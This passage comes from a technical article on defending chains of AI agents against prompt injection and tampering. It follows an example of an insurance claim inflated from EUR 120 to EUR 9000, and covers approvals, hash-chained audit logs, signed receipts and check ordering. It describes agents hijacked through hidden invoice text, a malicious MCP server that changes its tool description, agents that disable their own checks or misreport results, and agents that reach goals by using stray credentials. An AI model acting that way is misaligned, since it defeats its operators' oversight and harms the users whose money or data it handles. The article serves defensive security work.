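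| FIDES, one agent | 152 → 0 | Banking 98.8% → 52.5%, Slack 93.3% → 47.6%, travel 70.0% → 41.0%, office work 75.0% → 59.0% |
| SPA, one agent | 0.4% → 0.0% | 53.0% → 29.0% |
| CaMeL in each of several agents | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points lower, on a separate benchmark |
| Multi-CaMeL | 12.9% → 0.0% | 24.8 percentage points lower, on the same separate benchmark |

The zeros are less informative than they used to be, because the newest models resist most of AgentDojo's standard attacks without added protection. In tests of unprotected models by Peters-Gill and colleagues, none of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. *APPA* (2026) left AgentDojo out for this reason. On another benchmark, *APPA*'s defence stopped all 720 attacks while its agents completed 64% to 77% of their tasks.

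The losses in the last column matter more to anyone who wants to use these systems. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES blocks by design. CaMeL also needs policies written for each set of tools. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with less predictable tasks, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks.

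Better models reduce the loss. With GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the loss from using CaMeL in each agent was 13.4 percentage points instead of 21.6, and multi-CaMeL added less than one more point.

### A person may approve the wrong payment

The insurer could also show the claim to a person before it pays. A prompt such as "Pay EUR 9000 to user-4821 for claim 7731?" would alarm the user, who asked for EUR 120, but an insurance clerk who approves hundreds of claims a day would have no reason to object. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. The clerk's screen should therefore show the maximum from the user's signed authorisation next to the claimed amount.

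The approval must also apply only to that payment. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) ties each approval to a hash of the complete tool call, so an agent that changes the amount afterwards invalidates the approval.

Companies rely heavily on human approval. All 21 commercial agent systems that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined keep people involved in security decisions. But people get tired of prompts, and software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar ones, especially under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do.

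Letting users write their own permission rules in advance may not help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this. Agents in the group with such rules carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task, and users had approved 133 of them when asked.

People might pay more attention to each approval request if they received fewer. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES so that its agent takes the policies into account when it plans, and asks for approval only where a policy would otherwise block it. With one model, the average number of approvals across AgentDojo's tasks fell from 36.8 to 19.2, while the share of tasks completed fell from 75.7% to 73.2%.

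Part of the saving comes from asking the user to approve a document instead of each action based on it. For an email with ten small jobs, that means one prompt instead of ten. But a user who approves an invoice this way also approves any hidden text in it, so I would not recommend this for documents from outside the organisation.

### What the checks still cost

If everything an agent derives from sensitive data is also labelled sensitive, labels tend to accumulate and policies restrict more and more harmless actions. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" for tasks of 20 tool calls shared among five agents. With four sensitive calls per task, routing all messages through a central agent raised the share of restricted calls by about five percentage points compared with direct communication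 between agents. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped, but no arrangement solved the problem. The simulation included no way to lower a label, so a real system in which people can lower labels should restrict fewer harmless actions.

Somebody also has to decide which values need protection. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies strict checks to values that can change who acts, who receives something or which resource a call affects. Software that had to identify these values from their names and context missed 25.9% of them. A payment amount might not meet the paper's definition, so the insurer should list the protected fields of its payment tool by hand.

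Free text remains the hardest output to check. A doctor may have to explain in a letter why a patient needed an unusual treatment, and the insurer has to act on the explanation. A quarantined model can reduce the letter to a yes or no, which leaves an attacker only one bit to control, but that bit may decide whether the insurer pays. Checks on tool calls also don't catch a misleading summary that a person later reads and believes.

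### The receiver has to check, even if the sender already has

It is worth having the hospital check a claim before sending it, because this catches honest mistakes early and the hospital has information that the insurer lacks, such as which document an amount came from. But a hijacked agent may skip its own checks, and the insurer can't tell whether they ran. A field that reads "validated: true" doesn't prove that they did, because the hospital's agent wrote it. AWS's *Design principles* recommends validating messages between agents the same way as input from users and tools, and adds that "the agent itself is not a trust boundary".

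For the payment, the receiver's check is the one that matters, because the receiver acts on the claim and can choose what to compare it with. An attacker may have hijacked the insurance agent too, so the payment system, as the last receiver, should compare the amount with the user's signed limit immediately before paying, using code that no language model can change or skip.

An organisation has to block confidential data before it leaves, preferably at a gateway that its agent doesn't control. Once a hospital's agent has sent an insurer a patient's full medical file, the insurer can delete its copy but can't undo the disclosure.

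## What can an audit log prove about a chain of agents?

Suppose the insurer pays EUR 9000 on claim 7731 despite all these checks, and the hospital blames the patient agent. To find out who changed the amount, an investigator needs records from every agent in the chain, a way to match them and a reason to believe them.

### What each hop should record

For every request it handles, an agent or its gateway should record:

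- the authenticated caller, the principal and the authority the caller presented, such as a hash of the access token
- hashes of the message it received and the message it sent
- the result of any policy check, with the version of the policy
- each tool call, with its arguments
- the model and its version
- the time.

The message hashes narrow the search. If the hash of the hospital agent's output equals the hash of the insurance agent's input, the claim didn't change between them. But a hash doesn't reveal the amount, so the organisations also have to keep the messages themselves.

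*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar record with eight fields. The record separates the action the model proposed from the action the software carried out, so an investigator can tell whether the model chose EUR 9000 or a bug in later code produced it. It also includes hashes of the documents the agent read. If a hidden line in an invoice caused the change, those hashes show which file to examine.

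A short list of logged fields can leave out a value that an auditor needs. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a September 2026 IETF draft on agent identity has seven minimum audit fields, which include the requested action but not its arguments. An insurer that logged only these fields might record a call to "pay_claim" without the amount.

The insurer can't complete the list for the whole chain by itself. A2A hides which model the hospital's agent used, so only the hospital can record it.

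### One identifier for the whole chain

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines an HTTP header that links records from different systems:

```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The trace identifier follows the version number and normally stays the same along the chain. The next value identifies the sender's current operation, so each agent replaces it before calling the next agent. The final 01 means the sender may have recorded the request.

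For the disputed claim, the investigator might find these records, with the identifiers shortened:

| Record written by | Trace | Own operation | Caller's operation | Amount received | Amount sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient agent | 4bf9 | a2 | a1 | EUR 120 | EUR 120 |
| Hospital agent | No record | – | – | – | – |
| Insurance agent | 4bf9 | a4 | a3 | EUR 9000 | EUR 9000 |
| Payment system | 4bf9 | a5 | a4 | EUR 9000 | EUR 9000 |

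The insurance agent's caller used the operation identifier a3, but no log has an entry for a3, so the investigator knows a record is missing and can ask the hospital for it. If the other records are accurate, the amount changed after the patient agent sent the claim and before the insurance agent received it. Without the missing record, nobody can tell whether the hospital agent's model, a bug or a server along the way changed the amount.

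Trace identifiers work well for debugging across cooperating systems, but they are weak evidence between organisations. W3C allows a service to restart the trace at the border of its systems, because the identifier could let outsiders connect several requests to one person. A service also starts a new trace if it can't read the header. If the hospital's gateway restarts the trace, a search for 4bf9 won't find the insurer's records, and the investigator would have to match them by claim number or message hash.

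The header has no signature of its own, so a dishonest hospital agent can copy an identifier from another patient's claim. Tracing software would then group the two claims together. Signing the header with the rest of the request would show which identifier the hospital agent sent, but not that the identifier belonged to this claim.

#### Common names for what agents do

The header doesn't determine what the linked records contain. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, is developing common names for their contents. It calls the record of one operation a span, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming the span for a model call after the operation and the model. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.39 of the conventions added MCP, and version 1.41 requires the name of a tool-call span to include the tool's name. An investigator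 could then search for calls to "pay_claim" the same way across several frameworks.

The names may still change. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* had the status "Development". The project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports no official release there as of 21 August. Common names also don't prevent an operator from editing or deleting a span.

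### A hash chain exposes edits if someone else keeps the last hash

Suppose the hospital does have a log, with these three entries:

```
e1  09:59  received claim 7731, EUR 120
e2  10:00  sent claim 7731, EUR 9000
e3  10:01  received reply: claim 7731 paid
```

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the previous hash:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = *H*(*e*<sub>1</sub>)
*h*<sub>2</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>2</sub>)
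*h*<sub>3</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>2</sub>, *e*<sub>3</sub>)

An administrator who wants to blame the patient agent changes the amount in *e*<sub>1</sub> to EUR 9000. The entry no longer matches *h*<sub>1</sub>. If the administrator replaces *h*<sub>1</sub>, then *h*<sub>2</sub> is wrong, and correcting *h*<sub>2</sub> makes *h*<sub>3</sub> wrong.

But the administrator can recompute all three hashes and produce a consistent chain. Only someone who has kept the original *h*<sub>3</sub> can detect the edit. That one value, usually 32 bytes, is enough to reveal a change to any entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, therefore lets operators retrieve the latest hash and store it outside the system, where it can't be changed.

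Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. A plain hash chain exposed the changes at nine of the ten positions. It missed changes to the last entry because their software stored each entry's hash in the next entry, and no entry followed the last one.

#### Merkle trees make it cheap to check one entry

To check a single payment against the last hash of a chain, an auditor may have to process every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash remains. For four entries:

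*h*<sub>12</sub> = *H*(*H*(*e*<sub>1</sub>), *H*(*e*<sub>2</sub>))
*h*<sub>34</sub> = *H*(*H*(*e*<sub>3</sub>), *H*(*e*<sub>4</sub>))
root = *H*(*h*<sub>12</sub>, *h*<sub>34</sub>)

To prove that *e*<sub>3</sub> is in the log, the hospital gives the auditor *e*<sub>3</sub>, the hash of *e*<sub>4</sub> and *h*<sub>12</sub>. The auditor computes the root and compares it with the copy that an outside party holds. This is an inclusion proof, and the auditor doesn't have to see any other patient's claim.

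The proof for a log of four entries needs two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. The proof for a log of *n* entries therefore needs about log<sub>2</sub> *n* extra hashes, or 20 for a million entries. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

*Right to History* (2026) notes that the public logs of website certificates already work this way, and proposes the same method for agents. Such logs also offer consistency proofs, which show that a newer version of the log contains everything in the older one. If the hospital gave the insurer and a regulator different histories, the two could discover this by comparing roots.

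### Neither method exposes an event that nobody recorded

Suppose the hospital agent sends the claim for EUR 9000 but never writes *e*<sub>2</sub>. The software then chains *e*<sub>3</sub> directly to *e*<sub>1</sub>, and every hash and signature is valid.

Zhao proves that this gap is unavoidable if the agent's operator writes the only record. An agent that sent two authorised claims could have the same log as one that also sent an unauthorised third claim and left it out. An auditor who reads only the log therefore can't tell whether every claim was authorised. That would require a record kept by someone else, in which the third claim would have appeared.

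Proving a violation takes less evidence than proving compliance. Suppose the insurer says that every payment in December had a user's authorisation. If the record of authorisations is complete, one genuine payment order with no matching authorisation disproves this, even if other payment records are missing. If the record of authorisations has gaps, Zhao's answer is "undecidable", because the authorisation may have existed. To support the insurer's statement, the auditor would need evidence covering every payment.

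#### Real logs leave things out too

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem on coding agents. An agent's harness, the ordinary software around its model, makes the tool calls and usually also writes the log. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one harness's log, then made the harness omit a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

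They also found log omissions they had not caused. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and the resulting logs looked complete.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect tampering in a log. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs and asked readers whether anyone had altered them.

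| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

A second log, kept outside the harness, worked much better. It recorded all traffic with the model, every process the agent started and every file it changed. Programs checked each log against the other. With rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations in a new set of logs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones.

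On an earlier set, the programs found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. The researchers then extended the rules' list of harmless differences to ignore, which reduced the false alarms to one.

None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A second log provides limited protection if the same operator controls both. In the GPT-5.5 tests, the model provider had its own copies of all 708 model calls, and they matched the second log exactly. For a disputed payment, the bank's records could provide a similar check.

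### A receipt signed by both sides

In a chain that crosses organisations, the agent at the other end of a hop can provide the second record. Suppose the patient agent sends the claim as message *m*. The two agents agree on a receipt

*r* = (claim number, *H*(*m*), time)

and both sign it:

1. The patient agent signs *r* and sends it with the claim.
2. The hospital agent computes the hash of the claim it received and compares it with the one in *r*.
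3. If they match, the hospital agent signs *r* too and returns its signature.
4. Each agent stores the claim, the receipt and both signatures.

Now the hospital can't credibly say that the patient agent asked for EUR 9000, because the patient agent can produce a claim for EUR 120 and a receipt with the matching hash and the hospital agent's signature. Even if the hospital deletes its own copy, the patient agent's copy shows that the handover took place. These receipts cover the message itself, unlike the actor receipts in tokens, which authorisation servers sign.

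If two neighbours collude, both can delete their copies, so the hospital and the insurer could remove all trace of the third hop. The patient agent would still have its receipt for EUR 120, and the bank would still have a record of a payment of EUR 9000. The investigator would therefore know that something happened in between, but not what it was.

The hospital agent could also read the claim and refuse to sign. The patient agent would then have only its own record of sending the claim. It can't take it back, but it should report the failed handover and stop cooperating on the task.

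Kaul and colleagues propose a receipt signed by both the agent and the service that checks its actions. The receipt records the versions of all the rules that applied, so an auditor can repeat the decision later. This would help settle whether the insurance agent followed the insurer's rules. It is weaker evidence that nothing was omitted, because both signers may belong to the same organisation, and Kaul and colleagues assume that every receipt reaches a log that nobody can alter.

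Bindschaedler and colleagues link logs more simply, by having the receiving agent store a hash of the sender's log entry alongside its own entry. If the hospital later rewrites its entry for the outgoing claim, the new entry won't match the hash in the insurer's log.

### Logging costs little compared with running an agent

| System | Cost | What escaped it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log | Nothing among the edits, deletions and reorderings tested, but it can't detect actions that never reach the recorder |
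| Second log (Dai and colleagues) | 2.78 times the size of the logs it checks, or 1.08 times without repeated copies | 2 of 66 alterations |

The figures for Agent Flight Recorder are medians from artificial workloads. The slowest 1% of entries took about 30 milliseconds, because the software closes a batch after every 100 entries and prepares the batch's root for publication. Merkle trees also run on small devices. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports more than 130,000 entries a second with under 5 MB of memory, although these were not agent logs.

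Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the roots on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. They estimate that 100,000 entries would cost USD 6,885 on Ethereum and USD 2.30 on a network built on top of it. A hospital and an insurer with a contract probably don't need a blockchain, because they can agree on a timestamping service or a shared log, which Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge may be cheaper and simpler. A blockchain is more useful when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral third party.

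Structured fields also save investigators time. In one simulated attack, a text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search by field returned just that one.

### What even a complete log leaves open

#### Why the agent did it

A complete log might show that the hospital agent read an invoice with a hidden line and then sent a claim for EUR 9000. This order of events strongly suggests that the line changed the amount, but doesn't prove it. The investigator could run the same model on the invoice several times with the line and several times without it. If the amount changes only when the line is present, there is much stronger evidence that the line caused the change.

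The agent's own explanation is poor evidence. The hospital agent may have logged "amount corrected after an update from the clinic", but its model generated that sentence like any other text, and a hidden instruction could have caused it. The investigator should look for the update in the clinic's records. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log because it varies between providers and versions, raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and may be off limits under contract.

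An investigator who asks a model to read the log may get the same explanation back. In Dai and colleagues' tests, three models overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words. One of these models was asked only what had happened in 14 cases where the harness had invented a sentence, and each time it repeated that sentence as the agent's report.

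An audit log also can't prove what people intended. An approval record shows that somebody used a particular account to approve a payment, but not whether that person read the amount.

#### Events that sampling drops

Monitoring systems often record only a sample of requests, because recording everything is expensive. If the four programs that receive a request in the reimbursement chain each independently record a random 10% of requests, only about one claim in 10,000 will have a complete set of records.

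The flag at the end of the traceparent header reduces this problem, because later systems can keep the same requests that the first one kept. But an insurer that always followed the flag would let the hospital agent decide which claims go unrecorded. This is partly why W3C treats the flag as a recommendation. For payments, the insurer should keep a separate audit log without sampling.

#### Other people's data

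A full record of a medical claim may contain a diagnosis, bank account details and a doctor's letter. If every organisation in the chain keeps a copy, an attacker can steal it from any of them. W3C forbids personal data in its trace headers, but the logged messages are a much bigger risk.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each message with its own key and put only its hash in the chain. The hospital can then give an auditor the keys for three messages out of a thousand. But the software derives these keys from one key per batch, so anyone who obtains that key can read every message in the batch.

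*aiAuthZ* allows personal data to be deleted from a log that nobody may otherwise change. It erases the encrypted message but keeps its hash and the decision, so the chain still passes verification. To delete a message in Agent Flight Recorder, the operator has to delete the message's key and also destroy or replace the batch key, because the software can derive the message's key again from the batch key.

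The remaining hash can also leak information, because a computer can hash every plausible amount in seconds and find the match. To prevent this, the software should add a long random value to the data before hashing it, and erase that value together with the message.

#### A log doesn't stop the payment

The EUR 9000 has left the insurer's account by the time an investigator compares the records. The log may help to recover the money, and software that monitors the log in real time could raise an alarm before the next payment.

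An attacker who takes over the logging computer can also write false entries from then on and rewrite earlier entries that the software hasn't yet committed to an outside copy. With batches of 100 entries and one entry a second, the attacker could rewrite up to 100 seconds of entries. Smaller batches shorten this period but add publishing overhead.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems. These include AI for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I.

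| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Systems must meet this requirement before sale or use | They must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime |
| 19 | Providers, who develop a system or have it developed and market it under their name | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| 26 | Deployers, who use a system professionally | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |

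None of these duties applies yet. The Annex III rules were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now sets start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It leaves the text of the three articles unchanged.

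Most systems on the market or in use before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, even if the design does not change.

The insurance agent may not count as high-risk. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and public authorities' decisions about eligibility for essential benefits and healthcare. A private insurer's agent that only pays claims may fall outside both categories, while a public health insurer's agent is more likely to be covered.

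Even where Article 12 applies, it doesn't specify who should write the log or require hash chains or signatures. As Zhao points out, it also doesn't specify which records would prove a particular statement about an agent. A log written only by the agent's own harness could therefore comply, even though it might omit the claim for EUR 9000. Two technical standards on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, were close to completion in September 2026 and may add detail.

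## How are the controls put together at one hop?

The insurer still has to decide in what order to run its checks, what to do when one of them fails and which program should run them. When claim 7731 arrives from the hospital agent, this order works well:

1. Authenticate the caller. Verify the hospital agent's identity token and signature, the recipient address, the expiry time and the nonce.
2. Verify the inherited authority. The access token must name the insurance agent as its audience, and the user's signed authorisation must be genuine and still in force.
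3. Compare the request with that authority. The action, beneficiary and amount must all fall within it.
4. Validate the rest of the content, for example against the price list, and mark any free text as untrusted.
5. Decide whether to pay, refuse or ask a clerk.
6. Record the decision and the reason for it.
7. Order the payment.
8. Compare the payment system's reply with the order, record the result and answer the hospital agent.

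Some of step 4 has to come earlier. The schema check belongs just before step 3, because software can't compare an amount it hasn't read. A message size limit should come before everything else, because the US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that oversized or malformed input can make a server unstable.

The insurance agent's language model reads the claim only after step 4. It might then judge whether a doctor's letter supports the treatment. Its answer should be able to block a payment, but not overturn a refusal.

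The agent writes the first log entry before making the payment, because if it logged only afterwards, a crash in between could leave a payment with no entry. An investigator who finds an entry with no result knows to check the payment system for what happened.

### Why the cheap checks come first

Most of these checks are fast and deterministic (the same input always gives the same result). In Rajagopalan and Rao's tests, verifying a signature took about 0.09 milliseconds, while a check by a language model took 150 to 500 milliseconds. An insurer that receives 1,000 forged claims can therefore reject them all by signature in about a tenth of a second. If a model reads each claim first, that takes between two and a half and eight minutes of computing time and gives the impostor 1,000 chances to hijack the model.

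The checks have to run outside the model because a hijacked model could skip them or misreport their results. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies likewise want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when the agent must ask for human approval.

The whole sequence should run for every request. The agencies describe an organisation that checked a customer support agent's permissions only when the agent started. An attacker took over a scheduling component the agent used. Because the agent kept relying on its old "allow" decisions, the attacker could use the agent to manage customers' accounts, and then moved on to the agents that handled billing and refunds.

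### What refusing costs

If a check fails or can't run, the insurance agent should not pay. But this makes every service that the checks depend on a possible cause of an outage. If a payment needs *k* services, each available a fraction *a* of the time, and they fail independently, payments are possible for a fraction

*a<sup>k</sup>*

of the time. Suppose the insurance agent needs an authorisation server, a source of public keys, a nonce database, a policy engine and a log, and each is available 99.9% of the time. One such service is down for about 43 minutes a month. Together they stop payments for about 3.6 hours a month, and a chain of four hops with five separate services each would stop for about 14 hours.

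For payments, the delay is usually worth it, since a late reimbursement does less harm than a wrong one. An agent that pays when its log is unavailable also gives attackers a reason to disable the log. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance combines refusal by default with "graceful degradation", in which a system keeps some of its functions during a failure. The insurer could keep accepting claims and answering questions about coverage while holding payments until the log is available again.

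An agent may also respond to a refusal less predictably than ordinary software. NIST warns that agents may try several routes to a goal, and may even use credentials that someone has left accessible. A refusal should therefore state whether trying again could help. The agent should wait after "log unavailable, retry in ten minutes" and stop after "amount exceeds authorisation". If the hospital agent keeps sending variations of a refused claim, the insurer should suspend the agent's access and call the hospital.

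### Retries, timeouts and expired tokens

Suppose the insurance agent orders the payment and gets no answer within 20 seconds. The payment may or may not have gone through. If the agent tries again, the user could receive EUR 240, and if it doesn't, the user could receive nothing.

The usual solution is to make the operation idempotent, so that running it several times has the same effect as running it once. The payment system reserves claim number 7731 in its database before it pays, and stores the result afterwards. If a second order arrives for the same claim, the system returns the stored result instead of paying again. If the claim is reserved but has no stored result, the system first checks with the bank whether the payment went through. The NSA points out that MCP doesn't enforce idempotency and that developers may overlook it.

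If the hospital agent retries, it needs to keep the same claim number but use a new nonce and signature. Otherwise the insurance agent will reject the legitimate retry as a replay.

Retries also multiply along a chain. If the client and the three agents each try up to three times, the payment system could receive 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 orders for one claim, so only one of them should retry. Each caller should also have a longer timeout than the agent it calls, or the hospital agent may stop waiting while the insurance agent is still working.

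Some claims take longer to process than a token should last. If a clerk reviews claim 7731 at 14:00, the access token from that morning will have expired hours earlier. The insurer can keep the user's authorisation separate from the tokens instead of making the tokens last longer. The authorisation for EUR 120 might last seven days, and the insurance agent would present it to get a new five-minute token when the clerk has finished. The agent should then repeat steps 2 to 5, because the user may have cancelled in the meantime.

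### Where should the checks run?

The checks can run inside the agent, in a companion process beside it, or in a gateway that many agents share.

Software inside the agent has the most information. It can trace an amount to the invoice it came from, which a program that sees only the finished message can't do. The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* from OWASP, an online community that works on software security, defines hooks, which are points in an agent platform where a policy can intervene while the agent runs. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, also called ACS, uses a portable file to define where, when and how policies apply. Both are meant to make one set of rules work across frameworks.

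With this placement, the typical failure is that a hijacked agent switches off its own checks, which it may be able to do if it can run code in its own process. Each development team also has to install the hooks correctly, and an agent is unprotected if its team forgets.

A companion process, or sidecar, is a separate program on the same machine that handles the agent's incoming and outgoing messages. It can hold the private key so that the agent never has it, and it works with any framework. If it crashes, only one agent stops. But an agent that can open its own network connection can bypass the sidecar, so the operating system or network has to block every other route. An organisation with 200 agents also has 200 sidecars to update, and some will probably run old rules.

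A shared gateway gives the insurer one place to change a rule, block an agent or search the log. It can also detect when three hospital agents have claimed for the same treatment. Its main weakness is that traffic can go around it. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* cites Microsoft's advice to put MCP servers behind such a gateway and isolate AI traffic in virtual networks. The isolation closes the other routes. Agents that employees run on their own computers are especially hard to cover, and NIST notes that these often use the employee's own account and credentials stored in local files.

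A gateway that stores the credentials of every agent is also an attractive target. The Drift attack showed the danger of letting one product hold tokens for hundreds of companies. The gateway should fetch a short-lived token for each request instead of keeping long-lived keys. The NSA says that security proxies that can interpret MCP are still immature, and advises caution in using them for sensitive data.

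These placements can share one set of rules. NIST mentions AuthZEN, a standard interface through which programs can request a decision from an external policy engine. For the insurer, a gateway is probably the best place for authentication and logging. The payment system should still check payments against the user's limit itself, in case an agent bypasses the gateway.

Wherever the checks are placed, step 3 has nothing to compare the claim with if nobody recorded what the user allowed. Montenegro (2026) raises this objection to OWASP's standard in *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*, arguing that people often authorise a goal, not each action, and that no check at runtime can reconstruct the missing permission.

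### What official guidance asks for

The official documents agree on most of the basics, including giving each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible. They differ more on signatures, human approval and agents from other organisations.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want mutual TLS on every call between agents "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that a sender can't later deny what it sent. Mutual TLS doesn't achieve this, because both sides hold the same keys once the connection is open, so the receiver could forge a record of the sender's messages. The agencies separately ask for signatures on commands, which do provide evidence of who sent them. The NSA, one of the six agencies, gives more detail in its own MCP guidance, which recommends signing sensitive messages themselves and giving them an expiry time and protection against replay. It also recommends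 logging the exact parameters of each tool call, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result.

AWS wants a person to approve every critical action. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by several agents and a person for high-stakes ones. NIST is more wary, and compares frequent approval requests to attacks that send people login prompts until they press "allow". OWASP (2025) reports that confident explanations from agents have misled operators into approving harmful actions. Approval by several agents may add little if they all use the same model. The insurer should let ordinary code approve claims within the signed limit and have its clerks review only the exceptions.

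OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications is mainly useful for deciding what to defend against. OWASP says more than 100 experts contributed to it. Its ten risks include insecure communication between agents and cascading failures, in which one false signal spreads through an automated process.

NIST's practical work doesn't yet cover a chain like the one in the example. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demonstration project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The project would at first cover only agents inside an enterprise and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. Its list of standards includes MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, but not A2A. The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November, NCCoE's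 project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (it now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI"), still listed the draft project description as future work.

### How far practice falls short

The NSA writes that many MCP implementations have no authentication and that many keep no log or record very little, but it gives no counts. NIST says people commonly share their own credentials with agents. It bases its post on comments about the NCCoE proposal and conversations with the industry, and people who respond to a proposal about agent identity are not a random sample of organisations that use agents. These problems are probably widespread, but the two agencies' statements don't establish whether they affect a tenth of organisations or most of them.

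The evidence about logs is firmer, since Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks and none kept an independently checkable log. But a careful company may have added its own.

An organisation can at least scan its own network. The NSA recommends regular scans for MCP servers that lack authentication, have known flaws, run without approval or have unrestricted internet access. Servers can change ports, so the security team should compare each scan with the previous one.

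Scans won't catch a server that changes its behaviour after approval. In one demonstration the NSA cites, a malicious MCP server showed a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it after the second use. The new description led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. The insurer could store a hash of every approved tool description and block the tool if the hash changes.

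### Five tests to run

A team can test the whole sequence with invented claims and a copy of the payment system that moves no money. The team should first confirm that a valid claim for EUR 120 goes through, since a system that refuses every claim would pass most of the tests.

| Test | What the team does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Sends a valid request again before it expires, to every running copy of the insurance agent. Then sends the same claim with a new nonce and signature | Every copy rejects the first. The second returns the stored result, with no new payment |
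| Wrong audience | Presents a genuine token issued for the hospital's record system | Refusal before the language model reads anything |
| Widened scope | Adds "approve_reimbursement" to the hospital agent's permissions | Refusal, because the earlier hop didn't grant this action |
| Altered amount | Changes EUR 120 to EUR 9000. Then sends the same order directly to the payment system | Refusal both times |
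| Missing log entry | Deletes one entry, and separately stops the agent from recording one message | A comparison with the other party's records exposes both gaps |

To test the widened scope and the altered amount, the team should give the simulated hospital agent working keys and let it sign the changed claim. Without a new signature, the claim fails at step 1 and the comparison in step 3 is never tested. The log should therefore show which check refused each request.

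The team should also switch off the log and the policy engine, one at a time, and confirm that payments stop each time. AWS recommends continuous testing, and teams have good reason to repeat all of these tests when the model, framework or protocol version changes. Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025) describes FinBot, an OWASP security exercise that lets teams practise on a system other than their own.

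## Do several layers protect better than one?

A second check helps only if it can catch a failure that the first one missed. For example, a claim for EUR 9000 may pass the insurance agent's signature check but fail the comparison with the user's limit. The table shows what each control does about six failures when it works as intended.

| Failure | Authenticating the caller | Comparing the request with the user's signed limit | Validating the content | Audit log |
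|---|---|---|---|---|
| An impostor poses as the hospital agent | Stops it | Caps the loss | Rarely helps, because a false claim can look ordinary | Helps later, if the hospital has no record of the claim |
| A thief uses a stolen token | Stops it, if the token works only with a key the thief lacks | Caps the loss | Rarely helps | Helps later, as with an impostor |
| A genuine agent enlarges its authority | No help | Stops it | Catches implausible amounts | Shows the hop, if the records are complete |
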